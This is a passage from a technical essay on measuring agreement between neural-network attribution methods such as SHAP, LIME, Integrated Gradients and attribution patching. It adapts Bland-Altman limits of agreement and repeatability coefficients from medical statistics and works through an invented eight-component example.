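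The methods were measuring different quantities. Errors in the network can't explain the low correlations with mismatched benchmarks, because the same network's scores closely followed the matching benchmarks. The correlations for matching benchmarks exclude one version of relevance propagation, which discards negative contributions.

Comparing only signs misses much of this mismatch. A mismatched method still got the sign right about two thirds to three quarters of the time, which could be mistaken for moderate agreement. Some of that agreement is probably automatic, because multiplying a gradient by a positive input doesn't change its sign, and z is always positive once the system has settled into its usual pattern.

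Even attribution methods from the same family may not measure the same quantity. Gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with two versions of relevance propagation but only 0.68 with the version that discards negative contributions.

### What the theorems prove about disagreement

Researchers sometimes cite impossibility theorems as proof that attribution methods must disagree. The best known are in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) and concern methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

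The theorems make two main assumptions. The possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside a small region around the input. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any way the output could respond to one feature within that region, and any score for that feature, some model has both. The score alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output, and any test based on it does no better than random guessing in the worst case.

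With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output minus the baseline output, and this difference does not determine the slope at the input.

Every complete and linear method gives the feature the same score on the model in the proof. SHAP and Integrated Gradients would therefore agree on that feature, but neither would help to predict the effect of a small change. Sarpong and Commey are wrong to conclude from the proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) also misdescribes the proof as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP has both properties.

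Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models trained from different random seeds can rank them in opposite orders. This is disagreement across retrained models under one method, not between two methods on one model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested on eight datasets whether attribution methods could show if raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images. One can also measure the effect of a small change directly by running the model many times. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect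 over 90% of the features that matter, with no false alarms.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that common explanations are uninformative if we assume little or nothing about the model, but adds that they become informative if we can assume the model is robust or simple.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, all approximate the model with a linear function. The methods differ in where they fit this function and how they measure its error, which helps explain why they disagree. For example, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, while LIME switches features off.

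The "no free lunch" theorem for explanation methods states that if an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best single linear function for the whole model. So no explanation can be best everywhere, but this doesn't imply that any two particular methods must differ. If the model is itself linear, that minimum error is zero, so the theorem places no limit on how well an explanation can fit.

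Attribution methods can give different raw scores even on a linear model. Han and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 20 features to World Health Organization data on life expectancy. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the regression weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input recovered the weights multiplied by the feature values. This fits the split that Krishna and colleagues found among gradient-based methods on tabular data.

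When the researchers tested methods on a neural network by setting features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark can therefore favour a method simply because both measure the same quantity.

### Putting scores on a common scale

A simple remedy for mismatched units is to divide each method's scores by the sum of their absolute values, which turns them into shares of a total. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses this method to compare SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Patel grouped ages into bins and measured how much each method's score for age changed. The SHAP scores were in units of probability, but each LIME score was a slope per standard deviation of the feature, so Patel compared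 the sizes of the changes only as shares. Measured this way, SHAP changed more than LIME in every condition.

Normalising removes the unit but does not change what each method measures, so Patel's result compares a share of the total contribution with a share of the total slope.

Normalising also hides differences of scale. In the two-feature example, removing one feature at a time gives scores of 4 and 2, and Integrated Gradients gives 2.67 and 1.33. Both pairs become 0.67 and 0.33 after normalising, which looks like perfect agreement, although the removal scores are one and a half times as large.

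The same thing happens with the eight network components from the earlier example, whose scores add up to 4.60 logits for activation patching and 3.40 for attribution patching. Attribution patching's score for component H is about a third too low in logits but only 11% too low as a share of the total. Its score for component E is 22% too low in logits but 6% too high as a share. Because both sets of shares add up to one, the average difference between them is always zero, so it can't be used to estimate the bias between the methods as it would be in a clinical analysis.

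Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, preserve the scale by multiplying each LIME slope by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A slope of 0.02 per year, for someone ten years older than average, becomes a contribution of 0.20. They call the result directly comparable to a Shapley value. The units do match, but the two methods can still measure different quantities if the model is curved or its features interact. In the two-feature example, gradient × input and Shapley values also share a unit and a baseline, but gradient × input gives 4 and 4 while Shapley values are 3 and 1.

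Selbæk and Hammer's main proposal is to turn each explanation into a predictor. They sort a feature's values into 20 bins, average the scores in each bin and join the averages into a curve. Adding up the curves for all features gives a prediction, and its R² on new data measures how well the explanation reproduces the model.

Selbæk and Hammer tested this on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. When features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. As a control, they applied the same smoothing to the model's own predictions without any explanation. The control did worse than every explanation method, so the smoothing alone doesn't account for the results.

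R² puts all the methods on one scale, but it gives one number per method and no difference for each feature, so two methods could have the same R² and still give the same person very different scores. Interactions between features can also lower the R² of correct scores. For example, if x₁ and x₂ vary independently, no sum of separate curves can reproduce x₁·x₂², so even exact Shapley values would have an R² below 1. R² measures how well an explanation summarises a model, which is useful for choosing an explanation but can't replace an analysis of the differences between methods.

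### Three classes of pairs

Whether a difference between two methods counts as an error depends on which of three classes the pair belongs to.

| Class | Example | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Same measurand | Sampled and exact Shapley values, with all choices the same | At least one method is inaccurate |
| Convertible | Gradient and gradient × input | The same, once the scores are converted |
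| Not comparable | SHAP and permutation importance | The methods measure different quantities |

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, compared SHAP and permutation importance, which measure different quantities. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled across all patients, so it describes performance on a whole dataset. SHAP ranked high blood pressure first of 12 features, while permutation importance ranked it last. Kishore and Navaneethan suggest that after shuffling, the model could recover much of the lost information from related features.

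Kishore and Navaneethan report a rank correlation of −0.46 between the two methods, which was not statistically significant. Their figures are inconsistent, since the abstract gives 0.24 for SHAP and LIME but the introduction gives 0.11 as the highest correlation for any pair. Even a reliable correlation would not have shown that either method was faulty. They accept this and say that both results are valid.

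A pair of methods is convertible if a rule derived from their definitions turns one method's scores into the other's measurand. A slope fitted by regressing one set of scores on the other doesn't qualify, because it can hide the disagreement that the comparison should reveal. For example, multiplying every attribution patching score by 1.5 would hide most of the shortfall for the largest components.

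The class can also depend on the model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline give the same values if the model adds up separate effects of its features, but they can differ if the features interact. LIME and SHAP are convertible on a linear model if they use the same reference point. On most neural networks they are not comparable, though they may be nearly convertible where the network is nearly linear.

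Pairs with the same measurand are less common, and usually one method approximates the other. KernelSHAP, for example, gives exact Shapley values if it runs on every combination of features, so any error in a normal run comes from sampling. Activation patching and attribution patching also share a measurand if they use the same prompts, components and output measure. The gap of 0.41 logits for component H is then an error in the attribution patching score.

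## Limits of agreement, worked out on attribution scores

A limits-of-agreement analysis requires only subtraction, a plot, a mean and an SD. The eight invented components, each scored by both activation patching and attribution patching, are enough to show how the method works and how it can mislead.

### The calculation

The researcher first subtracts each component's activation patching score from its attribution patching score, so a negative difference means that attribution patching gave the lower score. The researcher then plots each difference against the mean of the component's two scores.

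| Component | Mean of the two scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.110 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.185 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.285 | −0.03 |
| D | 0.355 | −0.09 |
| E | 0.535 | −0.13 |
| F | 0.675 | −0.25 |
| G | 0.860 | −0.28 |
| H | 0.995 | −0.41 |

If we plot one method's scores against the other's, the points crowd along the line of equality and the differences are hard to see, as Bland and Altman (1995) point out in *Comparing methods of measurement*. If we plot the differences against only one method's scores, a chance error in a score changes both the point's horizontal position and the difference, so a trend can appear where none exists. We therefore plot the differences against the mean of the two scores, which is usually the best available estimate of the true value.

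The limits come from the mean difference, d̄, which estimates the bias, and the SD of the differences, s:

s = √(Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1))

limits of agreement = d̄ ± 1.96 × s

The factor is 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 SDs of its mean. For the eight components, d̄ is −0.15 logits and s is 0.149, so the limits are −0.44 and +0.14. Taken at face value, these figures mean that attribution patching scores a component 0.15 logits too low on average, and that about 95% of its scores should fall between 0.44 below and 0.14 above the activation patching score.

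These limits are estimates, and another sample of components would give different ones. Bland and Altman give the standard error of the mean difference as √(s²/n) and that of each limit as about √(3s²/n). A 95% confidence interval extends t standard errors either side of the estimate, where t is 2.36 for eight pairs. The interval is −0.66 to −0.23 for the lower limit and −0.07 to +0.36 for the upper limit. Their flow-meter data from 17 volunteers gave similarly imprecise limits. The lower limit of −80 litres per minute had a confidence interval from −114 to −45.

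In *Agreement Between Methods of Measurement with Multiple Observations Per Individual*, Bland and Altman (2007) expect the limits to hold for future measurements on similar individuals. With only eight pairs, the mean and SD are uncertain, so the factor 1.96 is too small for that purpose. A standard prediction interval uses 2.51 instead and runs from −0.52 to +0.22.

The calculation assumes that the mean and SD of the differences are about the same for small and large effects, that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, and that the pairs are independent. Bland and Altman say they left independence out of their early papers because nearly all statistical methods require it.

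### When the plot slopes

The eight differences fall steadily as the effects get larger, which breaks the first assumption and makes constant limits wrong at both ends of the scale. Under constant limits, attribution patching could score a component with an effect of 0.10 logits as low as −0.34, but its errors on the smallest components are only 0.02 or 0.03. The limits also allow it to overestimate a component as large as H, but it underestimates all the large ones.

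Counting the points inside the limits would not reveal the problem, since all eight are inside. One has to look at the plot.

A better description lets the expected difference change with the size of the effect. An ordinary regression of the differences on the means gives

difference = 0.078 − 0.456 × mean

The SD of the points around this line is 0.029, so the limits are the line plus or minus 0.06. Near component A they run from −0.03 to +0.09, and near component H from −0.43 to −0.32.

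Suppose a researcher has only the attribution patching score for component H, 0.79, and wants to estimate its activation patching score. Correcting for the average bias gives 0.94, with limits from 0.65 to 1.23. Correcting with the line gives 1.16, with limits from 1.08 to 1.23. The actual score is 1.20. Most of the disagreement in this example is therefore predictable, so a researcher could correct for it.

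Uncorrected scores can disagree even when the limits around a sloping line are narrow. Here, the uncorrected attribution patching score underestimates component H by 0.41 logits. The line was also fitted to the same eight components used to judge its fit. Allowing for this, the limits for a new component would be about ±0.08 to ±0.09. A different model or set of prompts might need a different line.

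The scatter can also grow with the size of the effect. *Bland–Altman Plot*, a guide from the makers of the statistics program MedCalc, handles this with a second regression, of the points' absolute distances from the first line on their means. The limits are then the first line plus or minus 2.46 times the second. The factor is 2.46 because the average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is about 0.80 SDs, and 1.96 / 0.80 is about 2.46. For the eight components, the limits widen from about ±0.03 at a mean of 0.1 to ±0.09 at a mean of 1, but eight points are too few to tell whether this widening is real.

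### When most scores are close to zero

Real attribution scores are less evenly spread than the eight in the example. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the attribution patching scores of a language model's components. In one of the two patching directions, the middle half of the scores lay within 0.0003 of zero, while the largest were about 1.2. In a normal distribution with the same middle half, a score of 1.2 would be about 2,700 SDs from the mean.

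Limits of agreement require the differences to be normally distributed, but not the scores themselves. Bland and Altman expected this to hold in medicine because subtraction removes most of the variation between patients and leaves measurement error. But the error in attribution patching comes mainly from its linear approximation, which works well for some components and badly for others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that just four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, a small language model. The differences can therefore have heavy tails too.

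Suppose the network again includes the 92 components that do nothing, with their small random scores. The limits for all 100 components are about −0.13 to +0.10, less than half as wide as before, although neither method has become more accurate. About 96 of the 100 differences lie inside the limits, close to the expected 95%. But the differences outside are for components E (narrowly), F, G and H, which have the four largest effects.

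Quantile limits do not assume a normal distribution. They are the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the differences, and MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot* lists them as an option for non-normal data. For the 100 components they are about −0.26 and +0.03, though some programs would put the lower limit nearer −0.19 because they interpolate differently between neighbouring values. The range extends further below zero than above it, which correctly suggests that large errors are underestimates. Under a common rule, quantile limits need at least 39 items, and many more to be stable.

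But even quantile limits fail if enough components do nothing. With 792 such components instead of 92, the eight that matter are only 1% of the total, and the limits shrink to about ±0.03.

Another remedy for outliers, which Vallejos discusses, is to replace the mean and SD with robust estimates that extreme values hardly affect. This makes sense in Vallejos's example, where the outliers are artificial noise added to 1% of the pixels in an aerial photograph of a forest. In a neural network, though, the extreme values may belong to the components a researcher is looking for, and a robust estimate would reduce their influence.

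It is better to decide beforehand which components matter and calculate separate limits for them. If we keep only components whose two scores have a mean above 0.05 logits in absolute value, the inactive ones drop out and the original eight remain. Selecting by the attribution patching score alone is riskier because it misses any important component that attribution patching wrongly scores near zero. A researcher who cannot run activation patching on every component could run it on those with high attribution patching scores and on a random sample of the rest.

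*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) also concentrates on the important components. Its main measure takes the five components with the largest activation patching effects, averages attribution patching's absolute errors on them, and divides by the range of the activation patching effects. For the eight components, this gives 0.232 / 1.10, or 21%. Adding inactive components does not dilute this average. But the measure ignores the direction of the errors, so a method that always underestimates can score the same as one that errs in both directions. And because it divides by the range, a single very large effect can make the same errors look small.

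### Why ratios often fail

When differences grow in proportion to the size of the measurement, medical researchers often take logarithms first. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the limits become ratios when converted back. Bland and Altman did this for two ultrasound measurements of how fast the heart muscle shortens, and found that one was usually between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other.

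For the eight components, the same calculation gives limits of 0.56 and 1.17 for the ratio of attribution patching to activation patching. The trend remains, with the ratio falling from 1.20 for component A to 0.66 for component H, so the regression limits describe these data better.

A logarithm also requires positive numbers, whereas attribution scores are often negative. Each workaround has a cost:

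- Dropping the negative scores discards components that push the output the other way, as well as every pair whose signs conflict.
- Taking absolute values makes +0.4 and −0.4 look identical.
- Adding a constant to make every score positive gives limits that depend on the constant.

Ratios are unstable near zero even without logarithms. If two methods score a component at 0.0003 and −0.0001, the ratio is −3, though a difference of 0.0004 logits would rarely matter.

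Mixed signs affect ordinary limits as well. Suppose the network has eight further components with the same scores as A to H but with the signs reversed. Attribution patching shrinks large effects of either sign towards zero, so the differences cancel and their mean over all 16 components is exactly zero, with limits of about ±0.41. A reader with only these figures would conclude that attribution patching had no bias, although it still underestimates the size of the largest effects by a third. On the plot, the points would fall along a sloping band through zero. Reversing the signs of both scores whenever their mean is negative restores the mean difference of −0.15.

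### Many prompts, many features

Researchers usually score each component on more than one prompt. Scoring eight components on five prompts each gives 40 pairs of scores, but not 40 independent comparisons. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on another, so if attribution patching underestimates a component on one prompt, it is likely to underestimate that component on the next.

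Bland and Altman's 2007 paper covers this situation. It treats each difference as the sum of the overall bias, an amount specific to the patient and a remainder that varies from one reading to the next. With components in place of patients, a one-way analysis of variance separates the two sources of variation:

within-component variance = residual mean square

between-component variance = (component mean square − residual mean square) / m

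Here m is the number of prompts per component. The SD for the limits is the square root of the two variances added together.

Suppose the eight components have the same average differences as before, and each component's differences vary across the five prompts with an SD of 0.10. The component mean square is 0.1116 and the residual mean square is 0.0100, so the between-component variance is 0.0203. Adding the residual variance gives a total variance of 0.0303, or an SD of 0.174.

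| Analysis | Limits of agreement | 95% interval for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variances | −0.49 to +0.19 | −0.28 to −0.03 |
| All 40 pairs treated as independent | −0.48 to +0.18 | −0.20 to −0.10 |
| Average over prompts first | −0.44 to +0.14 | −0.28 to −0.03 |

Ignoring the clusters hardly changes the limits here, but it makes the bias estimate look more than twice as precise as it is. Averaging first gives limits for five-prompt averages, which are too narrow for a single prompt. They are appropriate if the researcher will use five-prompt averages, for example to select a circuit. All three analyses assume that the differences do not change with the size of the effect, so the slope would need separate treatment.

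The limits also changed little in Bland and Altman's data. For 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients, the limits were −1.3 to 2.5 whether or not the analysis accounted for which patient each pair came from. Bland and Altman warn that the limits become too narrow as the number of pairs per patient rises, and cite a study that took 2,390 observations from seven patients.

The correction mattered much more in a larger example. *A scoping review of statistical methods for the analysis of method comparison studies* (Brousseau et al., 2026) covers 29 publications on statistical methods for repeated measurements. One of these compared a chest band with a standard monitor of breathing rate, using 385 pairs of readings from 21 people. Treating the pairs as independent gave limits of −6.4 to 3.2 breaths per minute. Bland and Altman's correction gave wider limits of −10.0 to 6.8. A mixed-effects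 model, which estimates the sources of variation together, gave the widest, −11.6 to 8.4.

In all three publications in the review that compared corrected with uncorrected limits, the corrected limits were wider. Brousseau and colleagues therefore recommend corrected limits or mixed-effects limits. They also state that mixed-effects limits were narrower than Bland and Altman's corrected limits, but the chest-band figures contradict this. The review describes the methods and their published results but does not test which limits best cover new data, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the two corrections.

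Bland and Altman use a different formula when the true value stays constant and each method measures it several times. The same situation arises when a study runs LIME or KernelSHAP repeatedly on one input with different random samples. The two methods' runs have no natural pairing, so the analysis estimates each method's random error separately and adds both to the variation between features.

An unusual prompt can also cause shared errors, because attribution patching may misjudge many components on it at once. Some medical studies have a similar design, in which several doctors read the same images. *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs* (2023) extends limits of agreement to such studies by separating variation due to readers from variation due to cases. It compared two programs for viewing images and found limits of −14.15 to 15.23 between the programs. The limits were much wider when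 different readers used the different programs, so much of the disagreement came from the readers. The same method could be applied to attribution scores by treating components as readers and prompts as cases.

The features of a single input also form a cluster. Ahmad and colleagues scored 784 pixels in each of 200 images, which gives 156,800 pairs of scores for any two methods. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores, and all the scores in an image depend on the same prediction. A confidence interval should therefore treat the data as 200 images. One way is to draw 200 images at random with replacement, recalculate the limits, and repeat many times to see how much the limits vary.

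Agreement may also differ between known groups. Wulff and Cangelosi found that attribution patching followed activation patching reasonably well in the early layers of their robot-control models but increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers. One pair of limits for all layers would be too wide for the early layers and too narrow for the late ones. *Tree models for covariate-dependent method agreement with repeated measurements in clinical research* (2026) offers a way to find such groups by modelling how bias and limits depend on patient characteristics. For a network, the characteristics could be a component's layer and type.

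### Completeness forces the mean difference to zero

Some attribution methods satisfy completeness, and for a pair of these the mean difference cannot measure bias at all. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores that two such methods give feature i, using the same output f, input x and baseline x′. By completeness,

Σaᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Σbᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = 0. The mean difference is this sum divided by the number of features, so it is zero for every input and remains zero after pooling thousands of inputs.

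In the earlier two-feature example, Integrated Gradients gave 2.67 and 1.33, and the Shapley values were 3 and 1. The differences are −0.33 and +0.33, so the mean difference is zero even though the methods disagree about both features.

Bland and Altman found the same mistake in a medical study that used two kinds of scan to measure each kidney's percentage share of a patient's total kidney function. If one scan put the left kidney five points higher than the other scan did, it had to put the right kidney five points lower. The researchers plotted both kidneys of all 20 patients, in effect counting every patient twice. Bland and Altman point out that the mean difference would have been exactly zero whatever the scans had found.

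For two complete methods, the mean difference equals the difference between their totals divided by the number of features. If it isn't zero, the methods may use different baselines or explain different outputs, or a numerical approximation may not have converged. None of these causes indicates which features a method favours.

Completeness also rules out two simple kinds of bias. One method's scores can't all be higher than the other's by the same amount, because their total would then be too high. For the same reason, they can't all differ from the other's by the same factor, unless the total is zero. The two methods can differ only in how they divide the total among the features.

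A researcher can detect such shifts by analysing each feature separately. Suppose two complete methods score the flu patient as follows:

| Feature | First method | Second method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Headache | +0.35 | +0.37 | −0.02 |
| No fatigue | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

If the difference for sneezing averages +0.05 over hundreds of patients, the first method consistently gives sneezing more credit. Analyzing sneezing separately also avoids the problem of clustered features, because each patient contributes only one difference. This approach works for tables of data, where a feature means the same thing in every row, but not for pixels in photographs, where the top left corner can show something different each time.

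The spread of the differences is still informative when both methods satisfy completeness. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) compared two such methods, one of which computes Shapley values by setting absent features to their baseline values. In a limited set of simulations, it found differences that were "not excessively big" and recommended choosing whichever method is more convenient. Limits of agreement for each feature would let readers judge the differences against their own tolerance.

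Activation patching is not complete, because the effects of patching components one at a time need not add up to the effect of patching them all. The mean difference for the eight components can therefore differ from zero, so its value of −0.15 is informative.

### Two criticisms from medical statistics

Silveira, Vieira and Siqueira (2024), in *Is the Bland-Altman plot method useful without inferences*, object that the Bland-Altman method has no built-in statistical test and leaves the researcher to judge agreement. They add that people often misread the plot by declaring two methods equivalent because most points lie inside the limits. Most points lie inside the limits whatever the data, because at least about three quarters of any set of numbers lie within 1.96 SDs of their mean.

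They propose three tests. The first tests whether the two methods have the same average. The second tests whether their random errors are equally large, by regressing the differences between the readings on their sums and checking for a slope. The third fits a line that allows for error in both methods and tests whether it matches the line of equality. They call the methods strictly equivalent if none of the tests is significant.

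The complaint about misreading is fair, but the proposed tests have a worse fault. They are unlikely to detect a significant departure in a small or noisy study, so they are likely to lead to a conclusion of equivalence. On the data from Bland and Altman's 17 volunteers, the tests gave p-values between 0.48 and 0.67, and Silveira and colleagues called the two flow meters strictly equivalent, even though the meters could differ by almost 80 litres per minute on the same person. Comparing the confidence intervals of the limits with a tolerance adds statistical inference without making a finding of agreement more likely in small samples.

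The second test would also be misleading for the eight components. The slope would be strong, which under this test indicates unequal random error, but it comes from attribution patching shrinking the large effects.

Borga (2022), in *Investigating the agreement between methods of different precision*, raises the opposite problem. If one method has more random error than the other, the difference plot can slope even when the bias is constant. Borga simulated 100 pairs with no true slope, in which one method's errors were nine times as large as the other's, and the ordinary plot had a slope of 0.10. In a second simulation, the false slope almost cancelled a true slope of −0.10.

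Borga's repair is to replace the plain mean on the horizontal axis with a weighted one that gives more weight to the more precise method:

(s_B² × a + s_A² × b) / (s_A² + s_B²)

Here a and b are the two methods' readings, and s_A² and s_B² are the variances of their repeated readings on the same subject. This recovered the correct slopes in both simulations, but it requires repeated readings or some other knowledge of each method's precision.

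The repair works for comparing sampled Shapley values with exact ones. The exact values have no random error, so the weighted mean equals the exact value, and the researcher plots the differences against it. The repair can't be used when neither method has random error, as with activation patching and attribution patching on fixed prompts, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Unequal random error could not explain the slope for the eight components anyway, because activation patching would need random errors with an SD of at least 0.31 logits, and the differences have an SD of only 0.15.

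### No published use on attribution methods so far

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no published study that reports limits of agreement between two attribution methods, so the analysis of the eight components is an original illustration with invented scores. AI researchers do use limits of agreement elsewhere. For example, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses them to compare the marks that different graders give the same exam answers, because the limits express disagreement in marks.

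The closest published analysis of attribution scores is in *Comparing machine learning classifier models in discriminating cognitively unimpaired older adults*, which applied LIME and SHAP to models that detect stages of Alzheimer's disease. It converted each method's scores into shares of a total and reported the mean absolute difference between the shares. That difference was low, but the methods agreed on the direction of a feature's influence only about half the time, roughly what chance would give. The shares have no signs, so comparing them misses this disagreement. Differences between signed scores can reveal it if the scores have a common unit.

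Other recent studies still rely on correlation and overlap. *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting* compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and permutation importance using only Spearman's coefficient. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching across the attention heads of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation was 0.983, Spearman's coefficient was 0.60, and the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%.

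The overlap supports using attribution patching to select the top heads, which was the purpose of the check. But the study also describes the result as strong agreement in the size of the effects, which a Pearson correlation cannot establish. The study already produced both scores for every head on the same trials, so a difference plot and limits of agreement would not require running the model again.

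## Repeatability: how far a method agrees with itself

Some attribution methods, such as LIME, give slightly different scores each time they run. A repeatability study measures this scatter by running one method several times on the same items under unchanged conditions.

The basic measure of repeatability is the within-item SD, s_w, which medical papers call the within-subject SD. To estimate it, we calculate the variance of each item's repeated scores, average these variances and take the square root. For example, a researcher could get repeated scores by running LIME four times on the flu patient and changing only the random seed, the number that determines which altered copies of the input LIME draws.

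| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.00067 |
| Headache | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.00060 |
| No fatigue | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00027 |

The average variance is 0.00051, so s_w is 0.023. The repeatability coefficient is the difference that two runs on the same item should stay within about 95% of the time:

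repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × s_w ≈ 2.77 × s_w

*Repeatability of Blood Gas Parameters*, a study of intensive-care patients, explains that the coefficient includes √2 because both runs contain random error, which makes the SD of their difference √2 times the within-item SD. For the flu patient the coefficient is 0.06, so if sneezing scores 0.41 today and 0.45 tomorrow, the change is within the range expected from rerunning LIME. The coefficient is in the same units as the scores, here probability, so a user can compare it directly with a tolerance.

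Three features and four runs give only a rough estimate. Bland and Altman's example in *Statistics Notes* (1996) uses four lung-function readings from each of 20 schoolchildren. The calculation also assumes that the error is equally large for every item. Bland warns in his teaching notes, *Measurement in Health and Disease*, that error may instead grow with the quantity being measured. One can check this for attribution scores by plotting each item's SD against its mean score.

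### How random error widens the limits of agreement

Random error in either method adds to the differences between them. If the errors are independent, then for single runs of methods A and B

SD of differences = √(s_d² + s_A² + s_B²)

Here s_A and s_B are the within-item SDs of methods A and B, and s_d is the SD that the differences between the methods would have if we averaged each method over infinitely many runs.

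Suppose two programs estimate the same Shapley values by sampling. They have no average bias, s_d is 0.02, and each program has a within-item SD of 0.01. The SD of the differences is 0.024 and the limits of agreement are ±0.05. If program B uses fewer samples and its within-item SD rises to 0.05, the limits widen to ±0.11, even though each program's average over many runs would stay the same. A reader who sees only the limits might blame a flaw in B's method when B needs more samples.

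Two runs of program B differ by up to 0.14, its repeatability coefficient. B agrees more closely with A (±0.11) than with itself, because A has less random error. A repeatability study is needed to show that ±0.11 is about as good as a single run of B can do.

*Correction to section "Measuring agreement using repeated measurements" in Bland and Altman* points out that averaging each method's repeated readings before comparing the methods does not change the estimated bias, but makes the SD of the differences too small for single readings. For the two flow meters, this SD was 33 litres per minute when two readings from each were averaged, and about 39 for single readings. A researcher who averages two runs per method but expects users to run each method once should add half of s_A² and half of s_B² to the variance of the differences.

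### What counts as a repeat

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes two sets of conditions, which *Repeatability of anterior segment measurements by optical coherence tomography* summarises for eye measurements. Under repeatability conditions the operator, equipment, calibration and environment stay the same, and little time passes between measurements. Under reproducibility conditions these factors can change. For attribution scores, the distinction might look like this:

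| What changes between runs | What the variation describes |
|---|---|
| Only the random seed | Repeatability |
| The number of samples, the particular background rows drawn, the software | Reproducibility |
| The baseline, the output or the rule for absent features | A change of measurand |
| The prompt or input | Often a real difference between inputs |

LIME and KernelSHAP depend on the random seed, so their repeatability is worth measuring. Integrated Gradients, activation patching and attribution patching have no random step, so their within-item SD is zero apart from rounding. This result is trivial, and reporting it as evidence of reliability would not inform readers about the method's accuracy.

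Papers use the terms for repeatability inconsistently. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) defines reproducibility as getting the same results when the pipeline runs again on the same data, which is closer to what ISO calls repeatability. It uses "stability" for sensitivity to random changes in the data or algorithm, and tests it by training models on different random splits of a dataset. Clinical papers are inconsistent too. *Intra-Individual Variability of Myocardial Blood Flow and Flow Reserve*, a study of repeated heart scans, assesses "reproducibility" with the repeatability coefficient. It is therefore safer to check what changed between runs than to rely on the name of the statistic.

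### How much scores change with the seed

Patel's comparison of SHAP and LIME on income predictions includes a simple repeatability study. Before testing the effect of grouping ages into bins, Patel explained the unchanged predictions for 120 people three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME, using a new seed each time. Patel calls the differences between runs a seed-noise floor.

The median difference in the score for age was 0.00033 for KernelSHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. These figures have different units, so their ratio means little. As shares of the total attribution, LIME's scores changed about five times as much as KernelSHAP's. LIME's feature rankings were also less stable, with a median Spearman coefficient between two runs of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for KernelSHAP.

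If the errors are normal and have the same spread for everyone, the repeatability coefficient is about 2.9 times the median difference. That gives roughly 0.001 for KernelSHAP, or a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability, which few users would care about.

Patel then compared the effect of binning with the floor. For KernelSHAP, the change in the age score exceeded the floor under all six ways of binning, by factors of 2.4 to 59. For LIME, it exceeded the floor under only two. Without the floor, a reader would probably have attributed all six changes in LIME's score to binning.

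The binned and unbinned runs shared a seed, so much of their random error cancelled out, whereas the floor compares runs with different seeds. As Patel notes, a change below the floor is therefore small compared with LIME's run-to-run variation but may still be real. A change may also exceed the floor and be too small to matter. For example, KernelSHAP's smallest change was 2.4 times its floor but only 0.0009 in probability. One still needs a tolerance to judge whether a change is important, because the floor only shows whether one could detect it between two ordinary runs.

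Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, used many more repeats. They ran each method 50 times per prediction, on 50 predictions from each of four tabular datasets. The methods were LIME, SHAP, a random baseline, and DiCE, which searches for input changes that would alter the prediction.

Conti and colleagues asked how far down the ranking the order of features can be trusted. They estimated the distribution of each feature's scores over the 50 runs, then calculated a distance between each pair of distributions that is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a chosen distance apart, which they set at 0.9.

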